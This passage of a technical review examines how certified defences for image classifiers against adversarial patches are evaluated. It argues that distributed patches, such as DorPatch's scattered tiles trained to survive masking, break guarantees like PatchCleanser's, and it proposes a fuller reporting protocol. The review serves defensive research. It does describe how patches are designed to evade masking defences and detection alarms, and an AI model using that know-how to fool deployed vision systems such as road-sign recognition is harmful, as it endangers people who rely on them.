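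A limit on amplitude is also harder to justify than a limit on area. The object a sticker has to fit on may restrict its size, but nothing physical stops an attacker from printing stronger colours. A certificate against faint patches is useful only if something else stops conspicuous ones, and neither human observers nor filters provably do so.

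## How evaluations of certified defences should account for distributed patches

Researchers have kept publishing certified patch defences since DorPatch appeared in early 2024, and most still evaluate them against one compact patch. None of the four papers reviewed here cites DorPatch or tests a patch split into more than two pieces.

### Four recent evaluations

With a vision transformer, CertMask certified 75.5% of ImageNet images against one square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues ran no attacks. They note in an appendix that their masks cover a patch of any shape if its width and height stay within the assumed limits. The masks also cover several patches that lie close together, but not patches spread over a wider area.

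HiCert, a detection method by Zhou and colleagues, hides one region of a picture at a time. It flags the picture if any masked version gets a different label from the unmasked one, or if the classifier's confidence in any masked version falls below a threshold. It certifies a clean picture if the classifier's confidence is below that threshold for every masked version it mislabels.

The proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch. The alarm sounds whether the network's label under that mask is right, and so differs from the attacker's label, or wrong, and so has low confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified 82.0% of ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, close to the 82.5% that the undefended network labelled correctly. However, the alarm also sounded for 48.6% of the clean pictures that the network had labelled correctly.

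*PatchDEMUX*, the defence for multi-label classifiers, treats each possible label as a yes-or-no question and runs PatchCleanser on each one. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, its average precision was 85.3 on clean images, and its certified average precision was 44.9 against one patch covering 2% of the image.

Mask-aware training retrains the classifier on pictures partly hidden by PatchCleanser's masks and leaves PatchCleanser itself unchanged. Saxena and colleagues developed it because a mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits. With a small, normally trained network, each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59% of traffic signs, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit pictures. Mask-aware training uses random pairs of masks and places extra masks near the centre. It raised certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5% for that network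 and by a similar amount for a ResNet-50.

| Defence | Main certified result | Patches assumed | Distributed patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CertMask | 75.5% on ImageNet | one solid rectangle of known size, 2% | not tested, and the appendix excludes widely spread patches |
| HiCert (detection) | 82.0% on ImageNet | one 2% square; in a side test, one rectangle or two squares, 1% in total | certified for two squares, but not attacked with them |
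| PatchDEMUX | 44.9 average precision on MS-COCO | one patch of about 2% | the basic method allows several patches, but nobody tested it with them |
| Mask-aware training | 60.0% on German traffic signs | one 2.4% square | not mentioned |

In HiCert's side test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 82.0% for one square patch and 80.2% for two with the same total area. False alarms rose more, from 47.1% to 61.2% of correctly labelled clean pictures. With the threshold set to 1, HiCert would certify every picture but also raise a false alarm on every clean one. A detector's certified accuracy therefore means little without its false alarm rate.

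### Whether a proof makes attack experiments unnecessary

The *PatchDEMUX* paper calls tests with existing attacks "not necessary" because its certified figures are lower bounds on performance under any patch attack. This view is common, and it is correct within the threat model if the proof and the code are correct.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that one counterexample within the stated limits refutes a certified claim, but not a claim about accuracy under a particular attack, which already allows for some failures. A distributed patch lies outside the limits of PatchCleanser's and PatchDEMUX's theorems and so refutes neither. Only an experiment can show whether these defences stop it.

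Attack experiments are useful within the threat model too, because they can expose mistakes in a proof or a program. In CertMask's main setting, for example, exactly six masks hide the whole patch, so CertMask returns a label that occurs exactly six times if there is one, and otherwise the most common label. Suppose a seventh mask hides all but a thin edge of the patch, and the classifier predicts the true label under that mask as well. The true label then occurs seven times, and if all the other masks produce the attacker's label, CertMask returns the attacker's label.

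The paper's four theorems are about how many masks it takes to cover a patch, and none of them rules this case out, so it is unclear whether 75.5% is a guarantee even against one square patch. An attack with an ordinary compact patch could show whether the problem arises in practice.

Certified accuracy alone doesn't show how often attacks succeed on images without a certificate, and that rate can differ widely between datasets. Zhou and colleagues attacked a simpler detector that only compares labels, using compact 32-pixel patches on 500 images from each dataset. The attack succeeded on almost all the uncertified ImageNet images, but on only a little more than a quarter of the uncertified traffic-sign images.

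### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* that certificates, as researchers now present them, may provide more "security theater" than security. They mostly discuss certificates that limit the distance between two inputs, but much of their argument also applies to patches.

They mainly argue that a certificate describes the nearest input with a different label, which need not be an attacked one. For example, a classifier that assigns the same label to everything with 75% confidence would get a certificate for every input, but the certificates would be worthless. In their view, a user learns something reliable only when a certificate is missing. Many DorPatch images pass PatchCleanser's agreement test and therefore get certificates, so even this signal fails to expose them.

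They also prove that a certificate for one measure of distance can be much weaker for another. For instance, a limit on the total change covers only tiny changes to each pixel if the attacker alters every pixel. Splitting a patch is worse for the defender, because PatchCleanser's guarantee disappears once no mask covers all the pieces, while a distance certificate still gives some protection after the change of measure.

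Cullen and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that any gain in robustness improves security, even if protection is incomplete. They accept this, but expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other precautions. They support this prediction mainly by comparison with differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data whose guarantees can also be used as advertising. The second objection is that certified defences are still research for technical users, so researchers needn't worry about public expectations. They reply that technical users also need to know the limits, and that less technical colleagues will read the same claims.

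As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper. The first objection is stronger than Cullen and colleagues allow. PatchCleanser restores most correct labels under a compact patch, the easiest kind to stick on an object, so a system with that protection is safer than one without it. Better reporting can correct false expectations while systems keep the protection.

### Stating which patches are allowed

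Area alone does not define a threat model. The number of pieces isn't enough either, because a thin line across the whole picture is one piece that no small mask covers. An evaluation should state the largest width and height of each piece, the number of pieces, where they may go, the total area and the amplitude. One way to write this is

M ⊆ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ, |M| ≤ a, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

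M is the set of changed pixels, each B is a box of w by h pixels anywhere in the picture, a is the maximum number of changed pixels, and ε limits the change to each colour value. CertMask's main result has n = 1, w = h = 32, a = 1,024 and ε = 1, so amplitude is unlimited. A DorPatch patch with a 3% budget has n = 30, w = h = 7 and a = 1,470. DorPatch limits the total change rather than the change to each colour value, so evaluators also need to state which measure they use.

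The next step is to report certified accuracy for increasing values of n, with a, w and h held fixed. Every patch allowed with one box is also allowed with two, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot rise as n grows. Published comparisons usually divide one square into smaller squares instead. That comparison is less clean because two 1% squares can't form one 2% square, so neither threat model contains the other.

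If a method can't certify anything against a patch split into more than two pieces, the evaluation should state this and report zero certified accuracy for those cases. Masking defences will usually reach zero at a small number of pieces. Someone choosing a defence for road signs needs to know whether that happens at three pieces or at thirty.

The evaluation should also report results from several training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies widely between networks that differ only in their random starting point. The variation was larger than most of the small improvements in published work, and networks that did better than average on one test set did not always do so on another. Saxena and colleagues trained only once per setting. Their gains of more than 50 points on two networks are too large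 to be due to chance, but an improvement of two or three points from a single run would be weak evidence.

### Attacking the defended system

Three attacks with the same budget are enough for a basic comparison: a compact patch within the threat model, a distributed patch trained to survive masking, and a distributed patch without that training. The evaluation should state that the guarantee doesn't cover the last two, so that readers don't mistake their success for an error in the proof.

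Attacking with a compact patch tests the defence's proof and code. No certified image should fail under this attack, so a single failure means there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

Testing with a distributed patch trained to survive masking estimates what happens when an attacker ignores the one-piece limit. The test should assume that the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch for it. In DorPatch, He and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the defence's settings, so running their code unchanged would be only a starting point. Against HiCert, for example, the wrong label must survive each single mask and keep a confidence above the threshold. DorPatch's patches only just produce the wrong label, so they might set off the low-confidence alarm. An attacker who knew about the alarm would search for patches that produce higher confidence.

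The version without mask training is the control. Without it, a reader might credit the whole effect to the scattering, when most of DorPatch's success against PatchCleanser came from the training. Testing against both versions also avoids overrating a defence that stops untrained scattered patches only because they are fragile.

Evaluations should also test every attack on the undefended classifier to check the attack's strength. Saxena and colleagues' patches left their undefended ResNet-50 with 76.6% accuracy, whereas the compact attack LaVAN fooled He and colleagues' undefended ImageNet classifier on more than 90% of pictures. The pictures and patch sizes differ, but an attack that fails on three quarters of undefended signs reveals little about what a determined attacker could do.

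An evaluation should report false certificates separately from ordinary errors, for example as the CRPE, because a system may skip human review of any picture with a certificate. This measurement matters most for defences such as MRCert, which are meant to certify attacked pictures. Next to this figure, the evaluation should give the share of clean pictures that pass the same test. For a detector like HiCert, the corresponding measurements are how many attacked pictures get a wrong label without an alarm and how many clean pictures set off the alarm.

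### Computing cost

A defence can often raise its certified accuracy by using more computation, so neither figure is informative alone. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), strong certified patch defences usually need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. HiCert falls within this range when it uses 36 masks, taking 155 milliseconds per picture compared with 4 for the classifier alone. Using four larger masks cut this to 20 milliseconds with little change in the share of certified pictures, but the false alarm rate rose by about five percentage points.

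The number of masking rounds is a poor measure of how much computation a defence needs. CertMask uses one round and PatchCleanser up to two, but by CertMask's formula, 48-pixel masks that cover every 32-pixel patch six times require 42 positions across and 28 down, or 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser usually needs only 36 classifier runs on clean images, so it would be much faster in this setting.

Cullen and colleagues recommend reporting memory, running time and how far the work can be divided among processors. Two defences with the same total computation may suit different machines, since masked images can be processed in parallel while interval calculations may need a lot of memory at once. Cullen and colleagues point to a competition for network verification programs that already uses shared code and fixed hardware.

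An evaluation against distributed patches should report how much computation the defence needs for each number of patch pieces, and how much the attacker used. A defence that survives 100 steps of optimisation may fail after 10,000, DorPatch's limit across its two stages combined.

### A sample report for PatchCleanser

Published figures cover much of such a report for PatchCleanser on ImageNet. The table of certificates combines results from Xiang and colleagues with ResNet figures from Lyu and colleagues' comparison. All of these certificates hold for patches of any amplitude.

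| Allowed patches | Certified accuracy | Network and pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One square, 3% | 50.0% | ResNet |
| One square, 2% | 53.0% | ResNet |
| One square, 2% | 63.2% | apparently a vision transformer, 500 pictures |
| Two squares, 2% in total | 45.8% | the same 500 pictures |
| Thirty 7-by-7 tiles, 3% in total | 0% | follows from the masks, for any network |

The attack results come from He and colleagues, who used a ResNet and a 3% budget for every attack. All figures are percentages of the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

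| Attack | Inside the guarantee | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with PatchCleanser | False certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compact patch (LaVAN) | yes | 6.2 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| DorPatch without image dropout | no | 4.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| DorPatch | no | 4.4 | 10.2 | 49.8 |

PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 81.4% with the ResNet. It runs the classifier between 36 and 1,296 times per image, and checking a certificate requires classifying 666 different masked images.

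The two tables use different samples, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. Lyu and colleagues' undefended ResNet labelled 82.3% of pictures correctly. If He and colleagues' network was about as accurate, the 50.0% of pictures with a certificate make up about 61% of those labelled correctly. Only 10.2% of the correctly labelled pictures kept the right label under DorPatch. Even if all of those had a certificate, about five in six certified pictures must have lost their correct label. A certificate against one square therefore did little to protect a picture from a distributed patch.

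Nobody seems to have published PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for three or more patches, the results of an attack optimised against its exact 36 masks, or the variation between training runs. The certified accuracy figures for two patches also come from a different network than the attack results, so the two can't be compared to determine how closely certified accuracy follows accuracy under attack as the number of pieces grows.

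### Whether the threat model fits the use

A defender could object that this protocol penalises a defence for failing against attacks its certificate doesn't cover. Every defence fails against some attacks outside its threat model. An attacker who can repaint the whole image will beat PatchCleanser, HiCert and any sparse certificate, and nobody would count that against these defences. It is hard to say why a test with thirty tiles would be fair if one with three hundred is not.

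A patch that defeats a defence outside its threat model proves nothing by itself. It matters only if an attacker in the intended setting could make it. Researchers should therefore justify each limit in the threat model by what an attacker can physically do and the resources it would take.

The four papers account poorly for distributed patches. The HiCert, PatchDEMUX and traffic-sign papers all cite Eykholt and colleagues' attack on stop signs as evidence that patches threaten real systems. That attack used separate black and white stickers, yet the main certificate in each paper covers one compact patch. Zhou and colleagues also describe an aircraft disguised with paint and a revolver covered in graffiti. Paint and graffiti need not stay within one small square. Zhou and colleagues partly address these cases by testing two squares, but they leave attacks on a few scattered pixels to later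 work.

For road signs, there is little justification for limiting a patch to one piece, because separate pieces are quick to attach, as He and colleagues found. A limit on area is easier to justify than a limit on amplitude, because a sign covered in stickers may attract attention, while a few bright stickers can pass for vandalism. Evaluations for road signs should therefore test patches made of several conspicuous pieces and report the result as a main finding.

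Evaluations should also explain their choice of patch size limit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, call it unreasonable and impractical that leading certified defences need to know the patch size. This criticism is a little too strong, since a defence set up for a large patch also covers smaller ones. But larger masks lower accuracy, which limits how large a patch a defender can plan for.

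One compact patch is sometimes a good model of an attack. If an attacker can only rent a single advertising panel in view of a fixed camera, the panel's edges limit the patch, and the camera's distance limits how large it appears. PatchCleanser's certificate then covers most of what the attacker can do, and failing against thirty scattered tiles is no reason to reject the defence. Someone who uploads image files, however, can change any pixel, so even a certificate against sparse changes needs an explanation of why that person would change only a few.

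If physical tests show that faint, scattered tiles don't work on a real road sign seen from a moving car, a defender could reasonably leave them out of the threat model. Conspicuous stickers in several places would still be a possible threat, and a certificate for a single square patch doesn't cover those either.
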